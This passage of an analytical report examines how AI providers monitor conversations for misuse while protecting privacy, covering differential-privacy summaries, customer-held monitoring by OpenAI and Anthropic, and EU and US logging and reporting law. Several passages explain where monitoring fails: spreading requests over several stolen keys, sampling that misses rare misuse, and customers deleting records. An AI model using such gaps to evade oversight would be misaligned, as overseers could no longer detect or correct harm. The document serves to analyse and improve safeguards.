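Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to add conversations, and most of the added conversations would never enter the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance. They think the Imperial audit did not rule out their attack, because the audit assumed an outsider working only from published results.

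Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence. If it draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, the target's conversation has only a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and nothing the attacker adds can raise that chance. Someone who discussed an illness in 50 conversations would have about a 12% chance that at least one was included, so the people with the most private information to protect may also be the most exposed. No one has shown that the attack works on the real system, but Anthropic's protection depends on assumptions about what an attacker can do.

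### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy does not need those assumptions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that resembles Clio but adds noise to the grouping, to the size of each group and to its list of common keywords. The model that writes the final description sees only those keywords, which come from a list of about 200, so it cannot repeat a detail from someone's conversation. The guarantee covers each conversation separately, not everything a person has written. It also applies only to the published summaries, not to the stored text behind them.

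The summaries became much less informative as the researchers strengthened the privacy protection. They compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chats. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics the copy found. At the strongest, it covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even that setting was not especially strict, since the privacy parameters of its stages add up to about 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

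Google has since obtained useful results with a much stronger privacy guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini. The total privacy parameter was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. The study still found around 800 groups, including people who put themselves in football broadcasts and people who made themselves bald for fun. Noise prevented precise comparisons on some measures, such as prompt length.

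Sampling helps to explain how the parameter could be so low. If each conversation has a probability q of entering the sample, an analysis with parameter ε inside the sample has an overall parameter of

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With q = 1% and ε = 1.6, this comes to about 0.04. The same sampling would make rare misuse almost impossible to find. If there were 50 dangerous conversations, a 1% sample would include an average of 0.5 of them. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also left out groups of fewer than 50 conversations.

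Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, tried to recover some of the lost detail. A system that discovers categories privately can publish only those whose noisy count passes a threshold, so it can miss uncommon ones. Their system uses a model to suggest categories that might be missing, then sorts conversations into them. Its accuracy on factual questions about the WildChat data was, on average, about 13 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. But the model can suggest only categories it can derive from its general knowledge, so a rare kind of misuse that neither people nor models predict could still go unnoticed.

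### What an operator can do with a total

Bluemke and colleagues hoped such techniques would let the owner of a model check its answers, for example in a therapy app, without learning about any particular user. That is realistic for some safety tasks.

| Safety task | Are anonymous totals enough? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a known kind of misuse | Usually | The change has to be larger than the noise |
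| Estimating how many users are in distress | Yes, on a large service | Classifier errors |
| Noticing a new kind of use | Sometimes | Small groups disappear |
| Finding mistakes in a safety classifier | Often | The models may share a blind spot |
| Stopping one account | No | The total does not identify the account |
| Reconstructing one incident | No | The total does not contain the conversation |

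Better engineering cannot change the last two answers. Differential privacy guarantees that a result would be almost as likely without any one person's data, and this protects a person planning an attack alone as much as a person asking about a rash. A result that reliably identified one abusive account would therefore break the guarantee.

An operator that detects a group of 50 abusive accounts in a noisy total can respond only in ways that affect everyone. It could make the model refuse a certain type of request or lower a classifier's threshold, but innocent users would then get more refusals. It could not close the 50 accounts or warn their victims. The same would be true of a larger operation, such as the attempt to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models through more than 4,000 users. OpenAI could easily have detected a group that large in a noisy total if it had thought to count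 those requests, but it could not have identified which users to block.

An operator could produce such totals without storing conversations by adding each classifier result to a running count and then deleting the text. As with a running score for each account, the operator would have to decide beforehand what to look for. Anthropic can use Clio to answer new questions about old conversations because it still has the text. Someone has to store the conversations for this to work, but it doesn't have to be the operator.

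## Monitoring records that stay with the customer

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced systems in which a business stores its own conversations and the provider's software checks them for misuse. This design, customer-held monitoring, came out of a commercial dispute that began when Anthropic told businesses they could use its most capable models only if the company kept their text for a month.

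### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept every prompt and answer from its "covered models" for at least 30 days. The company considers these models enough of an advance to create elevated risk if misused. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use.

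The rule overrode zero-retention agreements, including those made through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. It did not affect individual subscribers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. A business could keep zero retention in one part of its account and use Fable in another, though on Microsoft's platform this required a separate subscription. Customers who wanted zero retention for everything had to stay with older models.

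Anthropic argued that its software could not recognise some attacks without comparing many requests. It says no employee can read the stored text by default. When an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It can keep flagged text for up to two years, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out.

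Many customers objected to Anthropic holding the text at all, even if few people could read it. Anthropic later acknowledged that companies letting another firm store their data may have to notify all their own customers and change their contracts. Some companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the questions.

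Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero retention for its most advanced models. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a way for customers to keep the records themselves.

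Until that system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention again. The exception covers only customers' internal applications and certain products whose makers have agreed separate terms, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The exception is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument for the rule, because the company had insisted that effective detection requires stored data and then let some customers use the same models for months without it. Limiting the exception to internal applications keeps out most strangers who would reach Claude through a customer's product, but it doesn't prevent misuse through stolen keys, which is among Anthropic's best examples of why it needs stored data. The company apparently decided it could tolerate this gap for a while with customers it had vetted.

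### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's August announcement previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The company began introducing it in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

In the main version, the customer keeps its zero-retention agreement and sets up storage it controls. OpenAI's existing classifiers still check each request separately. The text stays in the customer's storage, where OpenAI's automated systems can examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert and OpenAI receives a safety signal containing only the category and severity. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot read the text that triggered it.

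The other version stores the text on OpenAI's servers. In August, OpenAI described this as an option for customers, who would control the encryption keys. In its developer documentation, OpenAI calls it Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off") and reserves the right to impose it. With prior written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers. It then keeps their text in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs, which its staff may review only if the law requires it.

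OpenAI also reserves a stronger power, called Safety Retention, which its August announcement did not mention. OpenAI may store text that its classifiers flag, and let employees read it, when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". A customer that chose OpenAI because Anthropic had overridden its zero-retention agreement could therefore face something similar, though OpenAI's terms apply it to one customer at a time and with notice.

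Private Retention may store only some requests. OpenAI's documentation for its Decisions API, which follows the same policy as its main Responses API, provides for keeping flagged content and a sample of requests. This could seriously limit the ability to find patterns. If an attacker sent 60 requests, none suspicious enough to flag, and the system kept a random 1% of ordinary requests, it would store an average of 0.6 of the 60. It would have only a 12% chance of storing at least two to compare. OpenAI could avoid this by sampling whole accounts, but it would then miss most accounts completely.

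### What it means for the customer to hold the keys

An existing OpenAI product shows how such an arrangement can work. It lets customers control the keys to text on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI creates a data key and encrypts the text with it. OpenAI then sends the data key to the customer's key service, usually at a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which encrypts it with a master key that never leaves the service. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted text. To read the text later, OpenAI needs the customer's key service to decrypt the data key.

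Neither a thief who copied OpenAI's disks nor an employee browsing the storage would get anything readable. But OpenAI needs the customer's standing permission to encrypt and decrypt, because otherwise its own software could not use the text. Any monitoring system that reads encrypted conversations must have the same permission. OpenAI's assurance that its personnel have no copy of the keys therefore does not rule out its software reading every stored conversation, which the software has to do to find anything.

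The customer gains the power to withdraw its permission, which would protect it if it stopped trusting OpenAI. But withdrawing permission would also stop the monitoring, so a provider would presumably treat a long loss of access as a reason to suspend the service.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the world economy. It opened a public beta on 23 November 2026. A request goes through these steps:

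1. The customer provides storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account and sets the encryption keys, access rules and audit log.
2. Claude answers the request as usual, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers can still block it.
3. The service writes an encrypted record of the exchange to the customer's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies.
4. Anthropic's software periodically scans the last 30 days of records for patterns such as an attempt to develop a weapon or signs that someone has stolen a key.
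5. If the software finds one, it creates a Safety Case, which contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the relevant conversations, but no prompts or answers.
6. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

The 30-day requirement therefore still applies, and only the location of the records has changed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic did not specify the length of the window when it announced the system in September. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the software would occasionally run 15-minute scans.

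When customers buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs that software and all the data stays in that company's environment, according to Pogorelec. This implies that Anthropic runs it for customers of its own Claude Platform, including the version hosted on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's Foundry platform does not have the system yet.

Anthropic's role in handling alerts has also become clearer since September. Its first announcement described flags going directly to the customer. Turow has since explained that Anthropic also gets an alert, without access to the conversation, and Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the company receives monitoring metadata. This makes the design much closer to OpenAI's and probably better for safety, since a provider that received no alert could not know that a customer had ignored one.

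The customer owns the records but may not be able to read them. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, reports from Anthropic's documentation that the records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot open directly. The records may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers. Anthropic may protect the format because competitors could train models on that reasoning. A security team that receives a Safety Case would need the company's ordinary logs to see what happened. If the company kept none, the team would have only identifiers for conversations it could not read.

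On the Claude Platform, the beta covers requests through the Messages API, Anthropic's basic interface for sending prompts, but not uploaded files, batches or sessions of its hosted agents. The exclusion of agent sessions matters because Anthropic wants the system to catch agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into a database.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and reading the records. The storage should cost little. A company that sends 100,000 requests a day, each with 50 kilobytes of text (about 8,000 words), would hold about 150 gigabytes at a time, which would fit on a phone. Investigating the alerts is likely to cost far more.

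### The arrangements compared

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI, customer storage | OpenAI, Private Retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anthropic, or the cloud platform where the customer buys Claude | The customer | OpenAI | The customer's cloud account |
| Keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, as OpenAI described it in August | The customer |
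| Automated access | Anthropic's safety systems | OpenAI's safety systems | OpenAI's safety systems | Anthropic's software, which Amazon and Google run on their own platforms |
| Human review by the provider | Approved reviewers, mainly for flagged text | None, except for possible child abuse images | None, except for such images or where the law requires it | None |
| Signal to the provider | The flagged conversation itself | Category and severity | Category and severity | An alert and metadata |
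| Enforcement | Anthropic investigates and acts | OpenAI acts, the customer investigates | OpenAI acts, the customer investigates | The customer investigates and responds, and Anthropic can still act |

In August, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the original disagreement in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position for customers who qualify.

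### A stolen key, used for two weeks

Suppose a thief steals a pump manufacturer's API key and uses it for 14 days to plan attacks on a chain of clinics. The thief sends ten requests a day, or 140 in all. Each looks like ordinary technical work, and a classifier that checks it alone has a one in 1,000 chance of blocking it. As in the earlier example of how weak evidence adds up, software that compares requests has enough evidence after 60 of them, so it can raise an alarm at the end of the sixth day.

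If Anthropic stores the text, one of its reviewers can open the flagged conversations, find the clinics' names, close the account and warn the clinics. If the reviewer does this the same evening, the thief can't send the remaining 80 requests. The reviewer may also have to read the pump maker's own work to tell it apart from the thief's.

With plain zero retention, a classifier has only a 13% chance of blocking any of the 140 requests, and a single blocked request would not reveal the theft. Ten extra requests a day would be hard to notice on the pump maker's bill. A running score for the account would trigger an alert on the sixth day, but the provider would have nothing to investigate.

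With Private Safety Processing and the pump maker's own storage, OpenAI would receive a signal on the sixth day showing, say, a severe cyber risk. It could suspend the account immediately. But the pump maker may also process its orders through the same account, and OpenAI could not tell from the signal which activity had caused it, so it might reasonably wait for the pump maker to investigate. The pump maker would also have to warn the clinics, because OpenAI wouldn't know about them unless the pump maker told it.

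Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would produce a Safety Case at the next scan after the sixth day. The pump maker's security team knows that nobody there works on clinics, so it could cancel the key in minutes. If the case arrived on a Friday evening and nobody read it until Monday, the thief would send about 30 more requests. If nobody ever read it, the thief would finish the job unless Anthropic acted on its own alert.

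All of this assumes that the thief uses a single company's key. The French-speaking activist whom Anthropic caught switched between keys stolen from several customers. If a thief spread the first 60 requests evenly over five companies' keys, the combined evidence would put the odds at 69 to 1 in favor of an attack. The 12 requests in any one company's storage would put them at about 4,300 to 1 against. A provider that holds all the text can compare the five companies' records. With customer-held monitoring, the records sit in five accounts under five sets of keys, and neither company explains in its announcement whether the software can compare them.

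Providers could probably solve part of this problem while leaving the text in customers' accounts. The software in each account could send the provider coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, so the provider could notice matches between customers. But fingerprints reveal something about the text, and customers might object to them for the same reason they objected to the 30-day rule. Without a measure like this, customer-held monitoring will be much better at detecting a long attack through one customer than a short one through many.

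### Whether this is still zero retention

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". Anthropic can fairly claim that it keeps no copy of the text. But under the new system a monitoring copy exists for 30 days, and software written by Anthropic can read it throughout that time, whereas plain zero retention leaves no monitoring copy anywhere after the model has answered.

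How much this matters depends on what records the customer already keeps. A bank that archives its employees' messages would only be adding an encrypted copy to a place it already protects. A small company that runs a counselling app may have chosen zero retention so that no record of its users' conversations would exist. To use the same model with customer-held monitoring, it would have to create that record and stop telling its users that nobody stores what they write, even if its contract with the provider still referred to zero retention.

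Keeping records with the customer lowers the risk of a large breach, because a thief would have to break into each customer's storage separately and also get its keys. But some customers have weaker security than Anthropic, and a thief who gets far enough into a company's systems to steal its API key might also be able to reach its cloud storage.

"Zero data retention" now refers only to what the provider keeps, and the customer may still hold monitoring records. "Provider-side zero retention" would be a clumsier but more accurate name.

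### When the customer is the abuser

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key, or when one of its employees misuses the model. It works badly when the alerts go to the people misusing the model, such as a company using Claude to defraud its clients, because they will not investigate themselves.

The provider can still act against misuse when the customer stores the records. OpenAI uses its safety signals for enforcement, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic. Both companies also choose which customers are eligible, and some, such as the largest banks, are unlikely to build biological weapons. But the virus research platform described earlier reached Claude through companies that had legitimate zero-retention agreements. In such a case, the alert would go to an intermediary, which might know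 almost nothing about its users and would lose revenue by removing them.

A dishonest customer also controls the storage. It could delete the incriminating records, or withdraw permission to decrypt them and blame a technical fault. A provider can detect missing or altered records by keeping a short fingerprint of each one, which contains nothing readable. It could then treat missing records as a reason to suspend the account, but it still would not know what they contained.

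Honest customers may ignore alerts too. Suppose a bank has 5,000 accounts and the software wrongly flags one in 500 of them each month. The security team then gets ten false cases a month. If a real theft happens once every two years, the team will see about 240 false cases for each real one, and someone might well start closing them without reading them. Help Net Security warned readers who run security for regulated firms that they now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank can afford to do this properly and may well do it better than Anthropic would, but a start-up with one security engineer probably can't.

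The provider therefore needs a rule for unanswered alerts. For example, it could give the customer a day to respond to a severe alert, then limit the account to less capable models if the customer doesn't respond. Without some such deadline, the safety of people outside the company depends on how well the company runs its security department, which they have no say in.

### False alarms and appeals

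Gogia said that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. The same is true of the burden of proof. If OpenAI restricts an account by mistake, the customer can check its own records, appeal, and choose whether to send OpenAI the relevant text. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* found little else in the August preview about how the company would handle false positives.

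Some customers have little choice. Suppose a law firm is defending someone accused of hacking, and the software flags its lawyers for asking a model to explain the malware in the evidence. The firm could show OpenAI the conversations to prove that the requests were legitimate, but they contain privileged material that it adopted zero retention to protect. The firm would have to either persuade its client to agree or accept the restriction and use a different model.

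When a customer says that a flagged pattern was an authorised security test, Anthropic can't read the text to verify this. It has to take the customer's word or restrict a possibly innocent account. An independent reviewer could help both sides. The customer would let the reviewer read the disputed conversations in confidence, and Anthropic would receive only a verdict. Law firms and banks already hire outside specialists on similar terms.

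False alarms may also take longer to fix. Anthropic promises not to train its models or classifiers on these records. This is good for privacy, but the company cannot learn directly from the law firm's conversations that its software flags the legal defense of hackers as hacking. It has to rely on customers' reports, and a busy customer may report only that the alarm was false.

In the abstract of *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without making human access routine. The abstract lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

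### What outsiders can check

A customer can check more under these systems than under a plain zero-retention contract. It can confirm that the records exist in its own storage and are encrypted with its own keys. Its audit log should also show when the monitoring software opened them, so the customer could notice if the software began reading records every minute instead of occasionally.

The log doesn't show what the software does with the text after reading it. A small update could make a system that looks for attempts to build weapons also look for mentions of a competitor's name, without changing the log entries. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the customer has some protection because Anthropic does not operate the software. But Amazon and Google have to run a program that Anthropic supplies, and the customer has to trust that they have examined it, or at least restrict what it can send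 out.

In September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticised both companies for publishing neither an independent audit nor the criteria that their software used to decide what was unsafe. The companies have good reason to keep some of the criteria secret, since an attacker could use a full list to avoid detection. This doesn't justify withholding an audit, because an auditor could inspect the software confidentially and confirm that it sends out only a category, a severity and a few identifiers. Gogia also considered verification the hard part of OpenAI's design. He thought the design itself was entirely feasible because security companies have worked with derived signals for decades.

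Remote attestation would provide stronger evidence. OpenAI has started testing something of this type. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an alpha test of Private Inference, which runs the model in a trusted execution environment to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing. Only a few companies have access. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, the announcement gave no technical details, customer names or launch date, and OpenAI is still acquiring suitable computing capacity.

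Private Inference protects the text while the model reads it, and Private Safety Processing deals with what happens afterwards. A customer that used both would get much stronger protection if the monitoring software also ran in attested hardware and independent researchers could inspect it. The researchers could then confirm what the software was able to send to OpenAI, but they would still have to read every update, which Trail of Bits found difficult with Meta's system.

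### Why individual users are left out

Neither company offers customer-held monitoring to individuals. OpenAI's system is for eligible business and API customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says data settings for the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans are unchanged. Anthropic still stores consumers' chats under its ordinary terms, so a person who asks Claude about a suspicious lump has less protection than a bank that asks it to summarise a spreadsheet.

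This is partly because few people have a cloud storage account with its own encryption keys and audit log, and those who lost a key would lose their records. An app could manage most of this for them, as messaging apps already manage encryption keys for users who don't know the keys exist.

Customer-held monitoring depends on the customer having someone other than the user who can receive alerts and act on them. When a bank employee misuses a model, someone else at the bank receives the alert and has a reason to act on it. An individual subscriber has no security department, so if software found signs that the subscriber was planning to poison someone, it could alert no one else on the customer's side. The provider would have to act knowing only the alert's category and severity, or someone outside the household would have to read the conversation.

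## What the law requires operators to delete, keep and report

European privacy law limits what operators may collect and how long they may keep it, while newer AI laws require some operators to keep logs and report serious harm. Most reporting duties begin only when an operator knows that something has gone wrong. This is partly why the two sets of rules conflict less than they seem to, but it also gives operators a reason to avoid finding out about problems.

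### Limits on collection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, which includes most prompts linked to an account. Article 5 allows a company to collect only what it needs for a stated purpose and keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. Article 6 requires a legal basis, such as consent, a contract with the person or a legal obligation. A company that keeps text for safety monitoring can rely on its "legitimate interests", but it has to weigh them against its users' rights. Health information and other sensitive data need a further justification under Article 9.

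The GDPR does not set a fixed retention period. A company may keep text for 30 days if it can show that it needs the text for that long, so a regulator could reasonably ask Anthropic for evidence to support its retention rule. The GDPR does not require zero collection either, since Article 32 requires security suited to the risk, and a company may need some logs to detect a break-in.

Installed software also has to comply with Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind website cookie banners. Anyone who stores information on a user's device, or reads information from it, needs the user's consent unless the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for or only serves to transmit a message. The rule protects the device itself, so it applies even to data that identifies nobody. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2024 guidelines, the article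 covers software that its maker has programmed to send information from the device.

A weekly crash count helps a program's maker, but the program works without it, so sending it probably requires consent. The commenter who doubted that Go's original opt-out plan complied with European law therefore had a good point, and the same doubt applies to AI coding tools that send usage data by default. When a user asks a hosted model a question, the exception to the consent requirement covers sending the prompt, and the GDPR governs what the server keeps afterwards.

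### Duties to keep logs

The main record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or prioritising emergency patients, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot or coding assistant is usually not high-risk.

The EU planned to apply most of these duties from August 2026. An amending law (EUR-Lex) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay does not formally cover the articles on monitoring and incident reports, but those articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems start on the later dates.

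From then on, the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article does not require the system to keep a copy of every input or send anything to its maker. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the log must include the input that led to a match.

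The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs under the provider's control.

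The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. This is the closest the law comes to requiring telemetry. But the data can come from deployers or other sources, so a provider could ask its customers for a monthly report instead of having the software send data. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this monitoring.

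The amended Act leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in force, so operators must comply with all three. One new article, which shows how these laws can fit together, allows companies to use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only if synthetic or anonymous data would not work. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

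The amendments will also let the Commission's AI Office order some operators to keep data they would otherwise delete, if the office needs it to check their compliance. This power covers AI in the largest online platforms and, with some exceptions, chatbots made by the developer of the underlying model. As with the New York court order, an operator that stores no text would have less to preserve.

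### Duties to report incidents

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. None of these duties requires developers to store conversations.

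The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists monitoring of prompts and answers only as an example of a safety measure. But it requires developers to describe how people have used a model, and to update their risk assessment if a serious incident or near miss undermines it. Anonymous totals could provide the description, but developers can't update the assessment in response to a near miss that nobody noticed.

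In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of the most advanced models. An older federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they have actual knowledge of it, and to preserve what they report for a year. It expressly does not require them to search for such material, so OpenAI's scans of uploaded images go beyond what the law requires.

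| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Duty to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, through monitoring after sale |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer learns of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Yes, but outside sources may be enough |
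| SB 53, California | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No general duty to monitor users |
| RAISE Act, New York | The developer learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | No general duty to monitor users |
| US law on child abuse material | The service has actual knowledge | As soon as reasonably possible | No |

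The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and it allows an incomplete first report. Reports on general-purpose models can also have gaps. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a developer must report what it knows and record what is missing. An operator that keeps very little data can therefore meet its deadline with a sparse report.

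### Who holds the logs in three cases

Volunteers who publish a free chat program that runs models on the user's own computer and has no telemetry have no chats to minimise or delete, although the GDPR still applies to any IP addresses that their download server stores. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the Act's exemption for systems under free and open-source licences, which does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or certain transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this isn't obvious. A person who uses the program privately has no deployer's duties under the Act.

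The volunteers can therefore comply without seeing any usage data. If a company turns their program into a tool for ranking job applicants, the company takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the volunteers would not have to help the company comply if they had clearly specified that nobody should turn the program into a high-risk system.

The second case is a company that hosts a highly capable model for businesses under zero data retention. For most requests, the company is a processor under the GDPR, which means it handles personal data on its customer's instructions. Deleting the text straight away fits that role. If the company keeps text for its own safety investigations, it generally must justify that use itself.

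The developer can also meet its duties to report incidents, but it relies on others to tell it about them. Suppose a newspaper reports that a customer's employee used the model to shut down a water company's pumps. Under the code of practice, the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer would know the date, the account and perhaps a classifier's score, but only the customer could supply the conversation. The report should also cover the chain of events and the root cause. If the customer kept no log, nobody could establish what the model had contributed.

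The third case is a hospital that uses a high-risk system to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The hospital holds the logs if the system runs on its own servers, but the vendor probably holds them if the system runs on the vendor's.

| Case | Who holds inputs and answers | Who holds other logs |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' chat program | The user | The user |
| Model hosted under zero retention | The customer, if it keeps them | The model company, for billing and often classifier results |
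| Hospital system on its own servers | The hospital | The hospital, for at least six months |
| Hospital system hosted by a vendor | The hospital in patients' records, and the vendor if its logs include them | The vendor, for at least six months |

Suppose the system ranks a patient too low on 1 March 2028 and she dies. The hospital realises on 5 March that the ranking may have contributed. It must immediately tell the vendor, and then the authorities. The vendor must report the death as soon as it suspects a link, and no later than 15 March. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance treats a vendor that does not answer within 24 hours as unreachable, and the hospital then takes over the vendor's reporting duties.

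If the hospital finds the error only in an October audit, it may already have deleted the log, because the six-month minimum ended on 1 September. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so a hospital that usually takes more than six months to review deaths should keep its logs longer.

A vendor that collects no telemetry could still comply by requiring hospitals to send it error counts and reports of harm. If its product relies on another company's model, the two companies must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. A zero-retention contract doesn't rule out such an agreement, but the vendor or the hospital then has to keep its own record of the model's answers.

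AI that reads scans as part of a medical device falls under the August 2028 date. For these systems, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, while the EU's medical device rules cover injuries. Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which could include many public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

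### The incentive not to look

If a legal duty applies only once an operator knows about an incident, the operator can avoid the duty by not monitoring for incidents. Suppose a company's model contributes to ten serious incidents a year. Journalists and victims uncover two of them, and monitoring would raise the number the company knows about to eight. Each known incident costs the company $2 million in investigations and lawsuits, and monitoring costs $1 million a year. The company then pays $17 million a year if it monitors and $4 million if it doesn't.

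Looking for incidents could pay for itself if the company caught them early enough to make them cheaper. In this example, the average cost of an incident would have to fall from $2 million to below $375,000. The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever other people suffer most of the harm and the company pays for finding it.

The law limits this incentive in several ways. American courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a probable crime as if they knew about it. This rule would rarely apply to a company that deletes everyone's text for privacy and doesn't suspect a particular crime. In a negligence case, a court can also consider what a reasonable company would have discovered.

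The law can also require operators to protect against misuse they should have expected. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that readily produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless their makers have taken reasonable measures to prevent it. These measures must also correct "observed or reported misuse". An operator that observes nothing still has to anticipate obvious misuse and respond to complaints. The ban also applies to open-source systems, so volunteers who added an image generator to their chat program would need safeguards but would not have to collect telemetry.

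A general duty to monitor would go further. In the example, a company saves $13 million by not monitoring, so if regulators caught half of the companies that failed to monitor, the fine would have to exceed $26 million to outweigh the savings. The RAISE Act's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would be far too small. A monitoring duty would also give companies a legal basis under the GDPR for collecting the data, provided that the duty was proportionate.

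A legal duty to search for child abuse material would rule out most of the designs that protect users by keeping nothing. Local programs would need a reporting channel, which users of open-source software could remove. In the United States, the duty could also make prosecutions harder, because courts can treat a search that the government compels as a government search, which often requires a warrant. Without one, a defendant could ask the court to exclude the evidence. This is a good reason to keep these searches voluntary.

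Article 72 is more moderate. It requires providers to monitor how a system performs but lets them choose the source of the information. A similar rule for general-purpose models could accept a mixture of user reports, classifier counts and records held by customers. Regulators could test how well a company detects harm by planting simulated incidents and checking whether it finds them, without telling it how many conversations to store.

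### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

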